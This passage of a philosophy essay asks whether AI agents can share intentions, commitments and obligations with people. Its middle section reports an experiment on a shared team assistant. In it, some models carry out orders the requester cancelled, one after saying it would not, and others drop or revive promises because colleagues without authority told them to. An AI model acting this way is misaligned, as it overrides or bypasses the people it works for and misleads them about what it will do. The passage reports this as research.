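The last candidate is the character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that users interact with "the Assistant", which is roughly like a character in a story that the model generates. Birch makes a similar comparison to argue that nobody is there, since Frodo Baggins is a character too. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the Assistant, unlike Frodo, can answer questions. Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates of their own, one that ties a character to an instance and another that ties it to the model. The second raises a problem for anyone writing a report with such a character, because the same character takes part in thousands of other conversations, and in most of them it doesn't know about the report.

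### Monday's partner and Thursday's

In the grant report example, it matters which of these the researcher has been calling "you". Monday's instance agrees to write the budget and leaves a note: "Budget by Friday, 4 pages. The researcher writes the results, 6 pages." When the researcher opens the program again on Thursday, a new instance starts with only this note.

| What she calls "you" | Is Thursday's partner the same as Monday's? |
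|---|---|
| The model | Yes, but so is everyone else's partner |
| The hardware | Probably not, and it may have changed during Monday |
| The instance | No |
| The thread | Yes if Thursday's instance gets the whole conversation, doubtful if it gets only the note |
| The character | Yes, if the same character appears again |

Chalmers ties his threads to conversational memory, so he might count a detailed note as enough to continue a thread. A two-line note is more like the doctor's notes in Birch's example. Birch's objection is strongest here, because the new instance has the same weights but very little information about what happened on Monday.

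If the researcher says "you told me you'd leave out the travel table" and that isn't in the note, Thursday's instance can only say it has no record of this, take her word, or invent something. It also doesn't know why Monday's instance settled for four pages, perhaps because she had argued that reviewers skim budgets. Without that argument, the new instance may reopen the question, or give up another page too easily because it doesn't know what the four pages were for. Her colleague might also have forgotten the argument, but he would probably remember that she had made one.

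The note also describes both partners in the third person. Thursday's instance has to work out that "the researcher" is the person now typing, so that it can say "you have six pages", and that it is the one who has to write the budget. These are the steps from "that person" to "you" and to "I" in the supermarket story. They are usually easy, but if the head of department opens the program first, the note may still seem to fit him, and the agent may tell him to work on the researcher's six pages.

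None of this has to stop the report. If Thursday's instance treats the note as settling what to do, its subplans can still mesh with the researcher's, and she can put a new proposal to it and get an answer. At a well-run medical practice, a patient can say "you put me on these tablets" to a doctor she has never met, who replies "yes, and we'd like you to stay on them". Her "you" refers to the practice. The researcher may similarly find it natural to talk to "the agent", meaning the model, the notes and the software that brings them together. She then has one partner for the whole week, although no single instance lasts that long.

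The surgery also shows how this arrangement can fail. If she leaves two windows open on Thursday, both instances read the note, and each replies "I'll do the budget". She gets two budgets from what she took to be one partner, and when she asks for a change in one window, the instance in the other doesn't receive the request. Two doctors who both answer for the practice can at least talk in the corridor, but the two instances need a shared file that each checks before it agrees to anything.

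### Whether there is anyone to give reasons to

A researcher could work smoothly with an AI system and still, in a sense, be alone. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, argue that AI offers no authentic "other" with whom people could exchange reasons. They start from Anscombe's idea that someone who acts intentionally can answer the question "why?" without having to observe what she is doing. They say such answers are meant for someone who can understand and challenge them. For example, a man who draws a robot can explain his shading to a friend, but if an AI tool did the shading, he can only say that it came out that way.

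People who act together often can't explain everything they do. An actor may not know why a play needs a certain scene, but can defer to the playwright, who does know, so their joint action still has a reason behind it. Zhang and Varshney think that a person can't defer to an AI tool in this way, because it isn't conscious and has no understanding to defer to. They take from Rödl the idea that joint action needs "consciousness of consciousness", in which each partner understands what they are doing and understands that the other does too. On this view, an AI tool that imitated a partner better still wouldn't be one, and people would only find that harder to notice.

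This is partly right. If the researcher asks why travel takes up a fifth of the budget, the agent will give her a reason, but models' introspection is unreliable, so that reason may not be what produced the figure. People also make up reasons afterwards, though one hopes the colleague in finance usually knows why he put a number in a table.

But reasons don't have to be reports of what went on inside someone. If the agent says that the funder requires two site visits, the researcher can look up the rules, object that one visit is enough and ask for a new figure. Zhang and Varshney describe work with AI as "static", which doesn't fit agents that revise their plans after an objection, or pairs that usually recover after buying too much of a common supply. Their remaining claim is that only a conscious partner could really be giving reasons. They mostly assert that AI lacks consciousness rather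 than argue for it. Even if they are right, they would still need to argue that bargaining over pages requires consciousness.

Fenoglio reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. He holds that only people make commitments and answer for them, and that no improvement in a model's abilities could change this, because the standing to do so isn't an ability. His objection is about what partners can hold each other to, so it could be correct even if the agent understands that the researcher is talking to it.

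Addressing someone may require less than either view claims. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that communication is complete when the receiver understands something as a message, whatever was going on in the sender. Elena Esposito extended this to algorithms, arguing that they can take part in communication without understanding anything. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, also notes that theories built around human speakers often seem ill-suited to systems like these. If Luhmann is right, the agent's counter-offer addresses the researcher as soon as she understands it as a message. But then the bank's message addresses Samuel just as well, and a fortune cookie addresses anyone who takes it as a message. We therefore can't use a theory that considers only the receiver to determine whether the researcher has a partner or has just received a message.

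A more useful standard, between these two, is that a partner should respond differently when somebody speaks *to* it than when it merely comes across the same words. The agent meets this standard if it responds to the researcher's "can you cut a page?" but not to the same sentence in an email she has pasted in. The bank's computer can't make this distinction. The standard doesn't require consciousness, and an agent can fail to meet it, as happens in prompt injection.

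### How much of the requirement an agent could meet

If partners only had to refer to each other as "you", an AI agent could do so easily, since even a bank's mass emails use the word. Referring to the particular partner one is dealing with is harder. An agent can do this in a conversation with one person, with the help of software that sends the messages to the right place, but it does so less reliably when several people share the conversation or someone else takes over the keyboard.

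When partners in a small-scale activity still have things to settle, each must be able to address proposals to the other and respond to those addressed to them. Current agents seem able to do this within a single conversation. Over several days, it depends on the agent's notes and on whether the researcher is content to deal with the whole arrangement rather than any one instance. These limits are mostly practical, and better records would remove a good part of them.

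Salje's four conditions require mutual awareness, and whether an agent could meet them depends on what awareness is. If awareness means keeping track of what the other person is attending to, an experiment could help. Suppose software notifies the agent that the researcher has gone home and won't read anything until morning. An agent that had been keeping track of her attention should stop asking her questions and leave her a note. If awareness has to be conscious, such an experiment won't settle the matter. Birch takes seriously the possibility of alien kinds of consciousness in language models, but thinks current methods of detecting it are too immature for a confident answer either way. The same uncertainty applies to a special second-person way of thinking, if people have one.

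On Eilan's and Rödl's stricter views, "you" requires another subject who is really there, and good record-keeping cannot supply one. If no such subject is there, the researcher is rather like the editor who writes to her co-author in April, not knowing that he died in March, except that the researcher gets a reply offering to cut the budget to three pages if she takes the travel costs.

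## What partners owe each other, and who can release whom

Suppose the researcher accepts that offer and moves the travel costs into her own section. On Thursday evening she opens the shared file and finds no budget in it. If her partner were the colleague in finance, she would feel entitled to complain, and he would probably apologise even if he had a decent excuse. He couldn't have got out of the job by quietly deciding to stop, though she could have released him from it. Some philosophers think that having such claims on each other is part of acting together. If so, an AI agent can be a partner only if one can have a claim on it, which is far from obvious.

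### Gilbert's three tests

Margaret Gilbert sets three tests for any account of shared intention. To pass the *disjunction* test, an account must allow that people can share an intention even if none of them has a matching personal one. In her example, two people plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each privately decides to go only halfway. Before either has mentioned this, an acquaintance asks how far they're going, and one of them says that they intend to go to the top. Gilbert thinks this answer is true.

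If she's right, the first part of the requirement is false, because partners don't each need an intention about what they will do together. But the example doesn't settle the matter. By the time the hikers meet their acquaintance, neither would look for the path beyond the halfway point or save water for it. On the planning theory, that is good evidence that the intention is gone. Each hiker still has a duty to tell the other, which may be why the answer sounds true.

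Gilbert also argues from Bratman's premise that people can make a binding agreement without intending to keep it, and adds that an agreement immediately gives them a shared intention. It follows that two people who insincerely shake hands on a plan share an intention to carry it out, even though neither personally intends to. Bratman could reply that an insincere handshake creates an obligation but no shared intention.

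The *concurrence* test concerns changing or leaving a plan. Two people are walking to town to shop, and halfway there one announces that she isn't going any further. Her companion is likely to think that she can't just decide that, though he would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded. According to Gilbert, no partner can change, cancel or leave a shared intention without the others' agreement, unless they have some special understanding. People can drop personal intentions whenever they like, so Gilbert concludes that no arrangement of personal intentions, however elaborate, is enough for a shared one. This conclusion goes further than the disjunction test, which leaves open whether Bratman's conditions are sufficient.

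Under the *obligation* test, partners owe it to each other to do their parts. Earlier on the same walk, the woman had slowed down, and her companion had complained that they wouldn't get any shopping done at this rate. She apologized and walked faster, which suggests that she accepted his standing to rebuke her. Gilbert distinguishes having this standing from being justified in using it. If a rebuke would make the woman seriously ill, her companion would still have the standing to rebuke her, but he ought to keep quiet.

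In Gilbert's own account, people share an intention when they are *jointly committed* to intend something "as a body". They create a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and all of them know this. They must then act, as far as they can, like a single agent with that intention. Because they created the commitment together, none of them can cancel it alone. A joint commitment isn't a sum of personal commitments, so it differs from the exchanged "I will if you will" that Velleman took over from her earlier work.

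An AI agent may do no better on Gilbert's account. Nobody has to show that it intends to write the budget, but the parties must really be ready, not merely say they are. Someone who doubts that the agent intended anything by Monday's "I'll do the budget" will also doubt that it was ready.

### Acting on a partner's decision

Abraham Roth describes another way in which partners have authority over each other. *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity* (Roth 2014) gives the example of a birthday dinner. I let you choose the restaurant because it's your birthday, you decide on an Indian one, and we go there. If I had treated your choice as a suggestion and then made up my own mind, you wouldn't have decided anything. Roth says that I act *directly* on your intention, much as I act on a decision I made last week without reconsidering it.

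Roth gives two ways in which this differs from simply taking orders, which involves no sharing. First, I can overrule your decision for good reason, for example if I find out that the restaurant is closed or that you ignored my interests when choosing. Second, the authority normally runs both ways. Once you've chosen the restaurant, I may decide how we get there, and my decision settles that for you.

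Roth thinks your decision is partly mine only if I consent to it and am entitled to your reasons. Consent alone isn't enough, since a patient consents to an operation without taking part in it. Suppose I'm driving in a strange city and my guide tells me to turn left. I don't know the route, but I'm still turning left *in order to* reach the road that leads downtown, because that was his reason. If a sign suggests we're heading the wrong way, I'll question him, whereas a soldier trained only to comply would just turn.

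Roth disagrees with Gilbert about leaving a plan. On Roth's view, if two people plan to eat at a restaurant and one finds out it is closed, that person can revise the plan without first getting the other's agreement. This seems more plausible than requiring everyone's consent to every change, though the person who changes the plan should still tell the other.

Suppose the researcher tells an AI agent to "keep the budget to four pages", and the agent then reads that the funder has dropped its page limit. An agent that does what Roth's driver does would respond to the reason for the instruction and ask whether the four pages still matter, rather than comply by cutting a necessary table. But an agent that acted on everybody's decisions in this way would also be a poor partner, because most people have no authority to decide for it.

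### Where the obligations come from

Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* is about the authority to make a claim on someone. In his best-known example, retold in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025), a man is standing on your foot. You can simply demand that he move, without arguing that the world would be better with less pain in it or appealing to his affection for you. In making the demand, you claim authority over what he does. You also treat him as an equal, because you assume he can recognise this authority and act on it. He can respectfully refuse if he thinks the demand is unwarranted, but he then owes you his reasons.

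As van der Rijt and colleagues present Darwall's account, every member of the moral community has the authority to make demands of others, so anyone can demand that a stranger get off their foot. In Gilbert's account, only the parties to a particular commitment have the authority to make demands based on it, so a passer-by can't demand that the woman on her way to the shops walk faster.

Bratman accepts that partners usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these come from ordinary morality. Partners may have made promises or encouraged each other's reliance. If so, it should be possible for partners to have no obligations, and Bratman offers several cases. Two people meet by accident on the street, walk together briefly and go their separate ways. An audience breaks into applause. Two admirers of Ayn Rand sing a duet after telling each other "no obligations". In another case,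 one partner has forced the other to take part.

Gilbert has answers to at least two of these. She says that the singers do have obligations, along with a side-agreement to act as if they didn't. On coercion, she thinks that if I threaten to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis, and you sincerely agree, you do owe me a game. You may be right not to turn up, and I may be wrong to complain, but I would have the standing to do so. These answers are consistent, but the first makes the obligation test very hard to refute. If a clear statement that there are no obligations counts as an agreement to ignore them, it's hard to imagine what a real case without obligations would look like.

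In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman argues that we can explain shared intention using the planning theory of individuals, without a joint commitment that has obligations built in. On this view, obligations are a second face of acting together, alongside the psychological structure that explains how it works.

Bratman starts with simple planning creatures and adds one capacity at a time, a method he calls "creature construction". Gilbert's *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* turns this into a sales contest, in which a customer called Dee wants human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. The Bratman firm offers creatures that each keep their intention only if the other does. Dee asks what happens if one of them simply changes its mind. The firm can add a moral sense, but it can't guarantee the results, since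 the creature might become a follower of Ayn Rand and quit whenever it liked.

The rival Gilbert firm builds creatures that understand joint commitments and can make them. Such a creature knows that it can't cancel the commitment by itself, and that the others may demand that it do its part or rebuke it if it doesn't. Dee worries that the creatures will be miserable, but she signs up after the firm assures her that they will often help and encourage each other.

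Dee may be getting less than she thinks, because a Gilbert creature could understand what it owes its partners and still stop. The woman who refuses to walk any further knows she owes her companion the rest of the walk, and she stops anyway. If a creature did the same, its commitment would survive and the others could still complain, but the table would be stuck on the steps. To get the table into the house, both firms need creatures that are motivated to do what they have taken on.

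The story is relevant to AI systems because both firms manufacture their products. Gilbert says that creatures might have joint commitments because somebody built them to. She also says that the resulting obligations aren't moral ones, and she doesn't give her creatures a moral sense. So on her view, neither an artificial origin nor the lack of a conscience rules out an AI agent making joint commitments. The agent would still have to understand what a joint commitment is and be able to make one, and the story just stipulates that its creatures can.

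### Who may cancel an assistant's promise

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) test one small part of this understanding in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, which simulates a company chat where a team shares one AI assistant. For example, Alice asks it to order monitor arms once the supplier's quote arrives, and it promises to do so. Later someone says not to bother, and then the quote arrives.

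Whether the assistant should still place the order depends on who cancelled. Let $c$ be the promise and $y$ the person to whom the assistant made it. Let $D$ be the people whom $y$ has put in charge of $c$, and $P$ the people whom the operator's policy allows to cancel it. The people who can release the assistant are then

$$\mathrm{St}(c)=\{y\}\cup D\cup P.$$

The operator is whoever runs the assistant, here the company. Being Alice's manager doesn't by itself put someone in this set, but a junior colleague is in it if Alice has put him in charge of the order.

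Wei and colleagues wrote fifteen versions of what happens after the promise. In some, nobody cancels. In others the person who cancels is Alice, someone she has named, another colleague, her manager or a piece of software, and some of them only hint that the order is no longer needed. A colleague may also report that Alice has changed her mind, in which case the assistant should ask her, or claim that the order is impossible, which it should check. In the last version Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead after all. With two policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of task and three wordings, this makes

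$$15\times2\times2\times8\times3=1{,}440$$

episodes. Two of the tasks served to tune the prompts, so the results come from the other 1,080.

An assistant can make two opposite mistakes. In an *override*, it carries out a promise even though Alice or her delegate has released it. In an *unauthorized release*, it drops a promise without asking Alice, because someone who had no right to release it told it to. An assistant that never dropped a promise would avoid the second mistake but make the first every time it was released, so a fair test has to measure both. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage without a stated policy and the second is the percentage with one.

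| Model | Override | Unauthorized release | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 32 → 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 36 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 25 → 35 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 29 → 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 35 → 63 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 50 → 81 |

The middle column includes some promises that the models simply forgot. Without a policy, Llama dropped 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, compared with only 8% for each of the first two models. Llama's 61% therefore doesn't show that it obeys outsiders.

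The small Qwen and Gemma models mostly overrode cancellations. When Alice cancelled directly, Qwen3.5-9B went ahead anyway in 69% of runs. In the transcripts, it replies that it understands and won't act, then acts a few turns later when the condition comes true. The larger Qwen model and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol hardly ever did this. But without a policy, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, when a colleague with no authority to cancel it told them to. gpt-6.1-sol was more careful about hints and automatic notices, and usually asked Alice about them.

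Nearly all the models also obeyed a bystander who revived a promise that Alice had cancelled. Without a policy, five of the six did so in 67% to 100% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

The one-paragraph stated policy allowed only the person who made a request, or someone they had named, to cancel it. A manager had no such power by default, and the assistant was supposed to check with the requester if anyone else tried. This largely eliminated the larger models' deference. It didn't eliminate overriding, and gpt-6-luna's overrides rose from 21% to 49%.

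Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep a ledger of their promises, which the software showed them after every message. They left out gpt-6.1-sol, which never overrode in the main runs. Even without the policy, the ledger cut overrides from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 4% for Gemma. Llama improved much less. But the models also wrote down cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, and then acted on them. With ordinary forgetting subtracted, Gemma's rate of unauthorized releases rose from 11% to 55%. The ledger and the policy worked best together, raising gpt-6-luna's fully correct rate to 83%, from 49% with the policy alone.

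The researchers attribute overriding to losing track of what has happened to a promise, and unauthorized release to lacking or not applying the rule about who may cancel. The results fit this interpretation well. A record that listed only who had received the promise made overriding worse in three of the four models most prone to it, presumably because it still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. The further claim that larger models lose track less but defer more is shakier, because the two Qwen models differ in version and numerical precision as well as size. But letting two of the smaller models reason before answering had an effect similar to that of size, which gives the claim some support.

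### Tracking a claim and answering for it

An assistant that gets all this right knows that only Alice can cancel a promise made to her, even if someone else speaks last or has a higher rank. Someone who couldn't understand this would be a very poor partner.

But a library's computer also records who may cancel a reservation. With the ledger and the policy in place, a system can respond correctly to a direct cancellation by looking up a name in a list, which ordinary software could do without a language model. Nobody would say the library's computer owes a reader the book. A good secretary can also keep perfect track of what her employer has promised to whom, and who has released him, without owing anyone anything herself.

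In the experiment, the software wrote the same promise into every transcript under the assistant's label before the test began, so the models only appeared to have made it. This was sensible, since it kept the wording constant. But the models also gave up nothing by keeping the promise, because they had no better offer to turn down. The results therefore can't show whether any of them would keep a promise *because* Alice had a claim on it.

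No one complained afterwards, either. A further experiment could let the assistant fail, then have Alice and an uninvolved colleague complain in the same words. An assistant that kept track of who had the claim should give Alice an explanation and ask what she now needs, while it might give the colleague only a polite reply. This would test answerability better than the existing experiment does, although it would still measure only behaviour.

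A more basic difference between these promises and a joint commitment is that Alice can release the assistant by herself. On Gilbert's concurrence test, neither partner in a joint plan can do that alone, so the researcher would need her agent's agreement to abandon the report. Hardly anyone thinks she needs it. She can close the program on Wednesday and never open it again, and it would be strange to say that she has treated the agent as the woman on the road treated her companion.

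Gilbert allows for special understandings, and one might say that people use AI agents on the understanding that they can stop whenever they like. That would explain why the researcher may close the program. But the two walkers in Gilbert's example reach their understanding by agreement, and the agent has never been in a position to refuse. If the researcher owes the agent nothing and never did, they aren't jointly committed in Gilbert's sense. They may still share an intention in Bratman's sense, as the admirers of Ayn Rand do.

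### Whether complaining to a chatbot is beneath us

van der Rijt and colleagues think that treating a chatbot as someone who can have claims is worse than a mistake. Their argument starts from Darwall's point that demands are reciprocal. When I accept that you have authority to make claims on me, I normally have the same authority over you. Chatbots, they say, can't respond to moral reasons and have no moral attitudes, so they can't return this recognition. If I give it to them anyway, I put myself below them, and so fail to respect myself.

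They compare chatbots to Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make a consul. Senators who had to ask for the horse's opinion and take its advice seriously would have humiliated themselves, because the horse could never treat them as equals in return. A chatbot is more dangerous than the horse in this respect, because it *seems* to return the recognition when it says "I'm sorry".

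They don't object to asking a chatbot for the weather, which is like using a cash machine. But they object to complaining to one, because a complaint also asks for a sincere acknowledgement that one has suffered a wrong. Even if the chatbot gives a full refund and says the right words, no attitude lies behind those words. For similar reasons they object to asking it for advice, and most of all to treating it as a friend.

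Van der Rijt and colleagues' premise about what chatbots lack is less secure than they suggest. They rely on what they call by far the dominant view, that language models have no beliefs, desires or emotions, but Cappelen and Dever reject that view, and much depends on what counts as a belief. Unlike Incitatus, some current models can also apply the rule that only Alice may cancel Alice's order fairly well once someone states it. Still, applying a rule about claims isn't the same as caring about the person who has one, and van der Rijt and colleagues need only deny that chatbots care. That denial seems reasonable on the present evidence, though nobody has proved it.

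The step from the premise to self-debasement is harder to accept. Suppose a passenger complains to a train company's chatbot. She is making a claim, but she isn't letting the chatbot make any claims on her. If nothing there can understand the complaint, it fails, like a complaint to an answering machine that has stopped recording. She has wasted her time, but it's not clear that she has lowered herself. The senators' case is different because Caligula was forcing them to defer to the horse, and the insult came from him. Similarly, if the company has ensured that no human ever reads complaints, it is the company, not the passenger, that offends her dignity, by failing to take her seriously.

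The argument about information also proves too much. Van der Rijt and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for the most *reliable* sources on the Middle East assumes that it can make normative judgements, which it can't. But people trust guidebooks to rate hotels and search engines to put better pages first without treating either as a fellow member of the moral community or accepting that it can make demands on them.

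Their argument does apply to one part of the grant report. The researcher told the agent that she would write up the travel costs if it cut the budget to three pages. If she feels on Thursday that she owes it *to the agent* to do so, and stays late for that reason, she is giving the agent an authority that it probably can't have or return. She can avoid this quite easily by treating the exchange as a way of fitting two pieces of work together, and writing up the travel costs because the report needs them.

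Gilbert might object that the human partner owes the agent her part in the non-moral sense that applies to manufactured creatures. This helps only if something can have the standing to rebuke without the capacities that van der Rijt and colleagues describe, and it's hard to see how it could. If the agent doesn't mind whether its partner has done her part, its rebuke is more like an alarm clock going off than like the complaint on the road to the shops.

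### Blame, apology and who pays

In practice people do tell AI systems off, and it can be useful. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of expectation. If a friend who always orders beer orders wine, I'm surprised but not annoyed. If he keeps his seat on the underground while an old man stands, I may well object. A commitment creates the second kind of expectation. The paper uses "blame" for any reaction that sanctions conduct, whether or not morality is involved.

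They apply this to Rackham, a robot that guided visitors round a space museum in the early 2000s. In their proposal, which they hadn't yet built, the robot would halt, look back and wait if a visitor stopped following, then go and ask whether everything was all right. If the robot went too fast, it would recognise a shout of "wait for me!", apologise to show the visitor that it had noticed the problem, and slow down to fix it.

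An AI agent can take part in blame and apology of this limited kind. The researcher can write "you left out the budget", and the agent can say sorry and produce one. But a person who apologises usually also says something about next time. An instance that apologises on Thursday may never run again, so its apology won't change anything later unless somebody saves a note. An apology that comes too easily can also end a useful complaint too soon. In the maze experiment, one of the two agents apologised for a conflict between their maps without finding out what had caused it.

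Van der Rijt and colleagues hold that an apology is worth having only if it is sincere. That seems right when a friend has betrayed you, but less so when a partner hasn't delivered a budget. Someone who wants four pages by Friday may reasonably prefer getting the budget with an insincere apology to getting a sincere apology and no budget.

Compensation is harder. When the colleague in finance lets the researcher down, he can make up for it by working through the weekend, but the agent has no free time to give up. It can redo the work, but the researcher or her department pays for the computing, and the agent loses nothing if the grant is lost. Any real compensation has to come from a person or an organisation with something to give.

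The developer, the company that trained the model, is one candidate. If it sold the researcher a service to save her files and the service lost them, she has an ordinary complaint against the developer. But the developer never agreed to write this budget by Friday and has never heard of the report. Its obligation concerns the quality of the product, and an agent could easily fail the researcher while the product was working as advertised.

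The operator is usually a better candidate when an assistant makes promises to other people. If a company puts an assistant in its team chat and lets it order equipment and tell Alice "will do", it seems fair for Alice to hold the company to that, as she would if a human office manager had said it. The company also sets the policy on who may release the promise, so it can't reasonably deny responsibility for it.

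In version B of the grant report, however, the researcher runs the agent herself. If it promises her colleague some figures and doesn't deliver them, he can fairly complain to her. If it fails *her*, she may have nobody to complain to, except perhaps the developer, and then only if the product was faulty. She is in roughly the same position as someone whose own reminder system has failed.

When there is a party to hold responsible, it is often different from the one doing the work. The colleague in version A does both, planning the budget, bargaining over its length and answering for it if it's late. In Alice's company, the assistant tracks her order and talks to her about it, but the company owes her the monitor arms. She can have a good claim against the company even though nobody there intends to do anything with her or knows that she asked.

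## Joint action with less demanding requirements

It's natural to say that a two-year-old who helps her father bake a cake is baking with him, even though she probably has no intentions about his intentions and no view on whether their subplans mesh. She also can't compensate anyone if the cake burns. If the two of them are baking together, then acting together requires less than Bratman's conditions describe, and an AI agent that fails some of those conditions may be as able to act with others as the child is.

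Pacherie (2013), in *Intentional joint agency*, points out that accounts of shared intention typically require considerable skill in thinking about other minds, and that young children seem to cooperate intentionally long before they have it. Young children are known to fail tests like the one in which Bob moves Alice's photo without telling her. This is a problem for anyone who treats Bratman's conditions as necessary, but not for Bratman himself, who claims only that they are sufficient.

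### A partner who stops

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, studied children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees. Each did four activities with a human adult, including social games and problems to solve together. At a set point in every activity, the adult stopped taking part. All the children tried at least once to bring him back by communicating with him. None of the chimpanzees did, and they showed no interest in the social games.

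The children may have been trying to restore a shared goal, as Warneken and colleagues cautiously suggest, or they may just have wanted the fun to start again and treated the adult like a stuck toy. Warneken and colleagues raise similar doubts about earlier evidence. An infant who makes a noise when a familiar game breaks down may only be frustrated, and one who takes the adult's turn may be imitating the adult or playing alone. The comparison with chimpanzees is also limited, since it involved only three chimpanzees and their partner was of another species.

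Varying what comes before an interruption is a better way to find out what the interruption means to a child. In *Young children's understanding of joint commitments*, Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues (2009) had an adult either agree with a child to play a game together or join the child's game uninvited, and then stop playing. The 24 three-year-olds reacted significantly more often if there had been an agreement, for instance by trying to re-engage the adult or waiting for her to start again. The 24 two-year-olds didn't distinguish between the two situations. In a second study, the child left instead, and children aged three and over were more likely to acknowledge leaving if they had agreed to play together.

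An agreement also gives a child more reason to expect the adult to stay, so the three-year-olds may have been surprised rather than let down. A later experiment makes this less likely, because it found behaviour that surprise wouldn't explain. In Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello's (2013) *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments*, children either agreed to assemble a puzzle with a puppet or worked on their own puzzle while the puppet did another. Those who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it unprompted and take over its role when necessary.

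These results count against some parts of the requirement more than others. The toddlers evidently wanted the activity to go on, and they addressed the person who had stopped by directing their appeals at him. Nobody has shown that they intended the activity to come about by way of *his* intention. Children seem to call a partner back before they think about what he intends. So if the part of the requirement about "you" means addressing the partner rather than having a special kind of thought, it may be less intellectually demanding than the part about meshing.

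### Two partners and a whole group

Tomasello (2025), in *Shared Intentionality*, distinguishes joint intentionality from collective intentionality. Joint intentionality holds between particular partners, "you" and "me". Each has the goal that they act together, and they know together that they both have it. Each also has a role and a perspective on what they are both attending to. Because either might be tempted to drop out, they may begin with a joint commitment, which can be as short as "Want to play?" and "Sure". This commitment entitles each to protest if the other neglects their role or afterwards takes more than a fair share.

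Collective intentionality holds between the members of a cultural group, many of whom are strangers. Conventions allow these strangers to coordinate, and members both follow the group's norms and make sure that others do. A child who says "you said you'd help me" is relying on something between her and one other person, whereas if she says "that's not how you play it", she is speaking for a group and would say it to anyone.

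Tomasello thinks that only humans do these things. Carpenter (2009) holds that everything from language and social institutions to going out to lunch together depends on both the skills and the *motivation* to share goals and intentions. Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, objects that Tomasello and his colleague Hannes Rakoczy take chimpanzees' lack of interest in doing something as evidence that they can't understand it. She thinks that chimpanzees prefer to act alone but can work together when they need to. In the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast, a chimpanzee may set out to drive prey towards another member of its group. Kaufmann argues that individual intentions with meshing subplans are enough to make these animals a hunting team, and that such intentions don't require language or concepts. She grants that this is very controversial, since each animal might just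 be after the same prey at the same time. Tomasello replies that if apes did share intentions, it would be unclear why they haven't created a culture like ours. But a culture like ours may require much more than the ability to hunt together.

A child learns a group's conventions from the partners it already has. Developers train a language model on text by a vast number of strangers, so it learns how people conventionally reply to "Want to play?" before it has a partner. The model's "Sure" is therefore weaker evidence of a joint commitment than a three-year-old's, at least until we see what the model does when its partner stops taking part.

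### Asking what "we" should do

Pacherie calls her less demanding notion "shared intention lite". She builds it from the concepts of framing, group identification and team reasoning, which she takes from Michael Bacharach's work on how people reason as a team. A simple game called Hi-Lo shows how these concepts fit together.

Suppose two children want to carry a box of toys into the garden. There is a big box and a small one, each takes two to lift, and the children have to run to one or the other at the same moment. The numbers in each cell of the table show how good the result is for the first child and the second, in that order.

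| | Second child runs to the big box | Second child runs to the small box |
|---|---|---|
| First child runs to the big box | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First child runs to the small box | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The big box is obviously the sensible choice, but it's surprisingly hard to reach this conclusion by asking "what should *I* do?" If $p$ is the chance that the second child runs to the big box, the first can expect $2p$ from the big box and $1-p$ from the small one. The big box is better only if

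$$2p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

So the first child has to estimate $p$, which depends on what the second child expects of *her*, and so on. If each expects the other to run to the small box, neither has a reason to do anything else.

A child who reasons as a member of a team asks what *we* should do. She sees the boxes as a problem for "us" (framing) and counts herself as one of us (group identification). She then compares the four combinations, finds that the big box is best for the two of them, and does her part (team reasoning). She doesn't need to work out what the other child thinks she thinks, so she can reason this way even if she is bad at that. She also doesn't need to think of him as "you", though it would still be sensible to look over and check that he is taking part.

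Pacherie says that her account also has limits, and that these may explain why people sometimes need other routes to a shared intention. One limit appears in the grant report. If six pages of results and four of budget are as good as seven and three, asking what "we" should do gives two answers, and the partners have to bargain.

Team reasoning is also easy to program. A few lines of code can compare the four combinations, choose the one with the highest total and carry out one part of it. Unless we say that such a program shares intentions, this account has to rely mainly on group identification to distinguish shared intention from what the program does. But it isn't clear what it would mean for a program to count itself as one of "us", beyond adding up both players' points.

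### A plan that only the adult can see

Wilby (2020), in *Modest Sociality, Minimal Cooperation and Natural Intersubjectivity*, keeps Bratman's account for adults and asks how a shared plan comes to guide their movements. Plans are general at first, so someone who intends to cook beans tonight still has to pick out *that* tin and *that* pan by attending to them. Two people making a hollandaise sauce need joint attention, in which both attend to the pan and both are aware of this whole situation. Wilby argues that it isn't enough for each to notice what the other is looking at. If I suspect that you think I'm foolish and inattentive, I'll expect you to keep interfering and will try to compensate, even though that won't help us make the sauce.

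Wilby compares a shared plan to a wall chart that both partners can edit, with a box for each step. Adults start with the overall aim and fill in the steps as they go. A child starts with a single step, such as stirring the cake mix. She senses that it belongs to something larger but doesn't know what the other steps are. By joining in, she gradually learns how steps make up a plan and what it is to share one. The adult does almost all the guiding, and plans as if the child were an equal partner.

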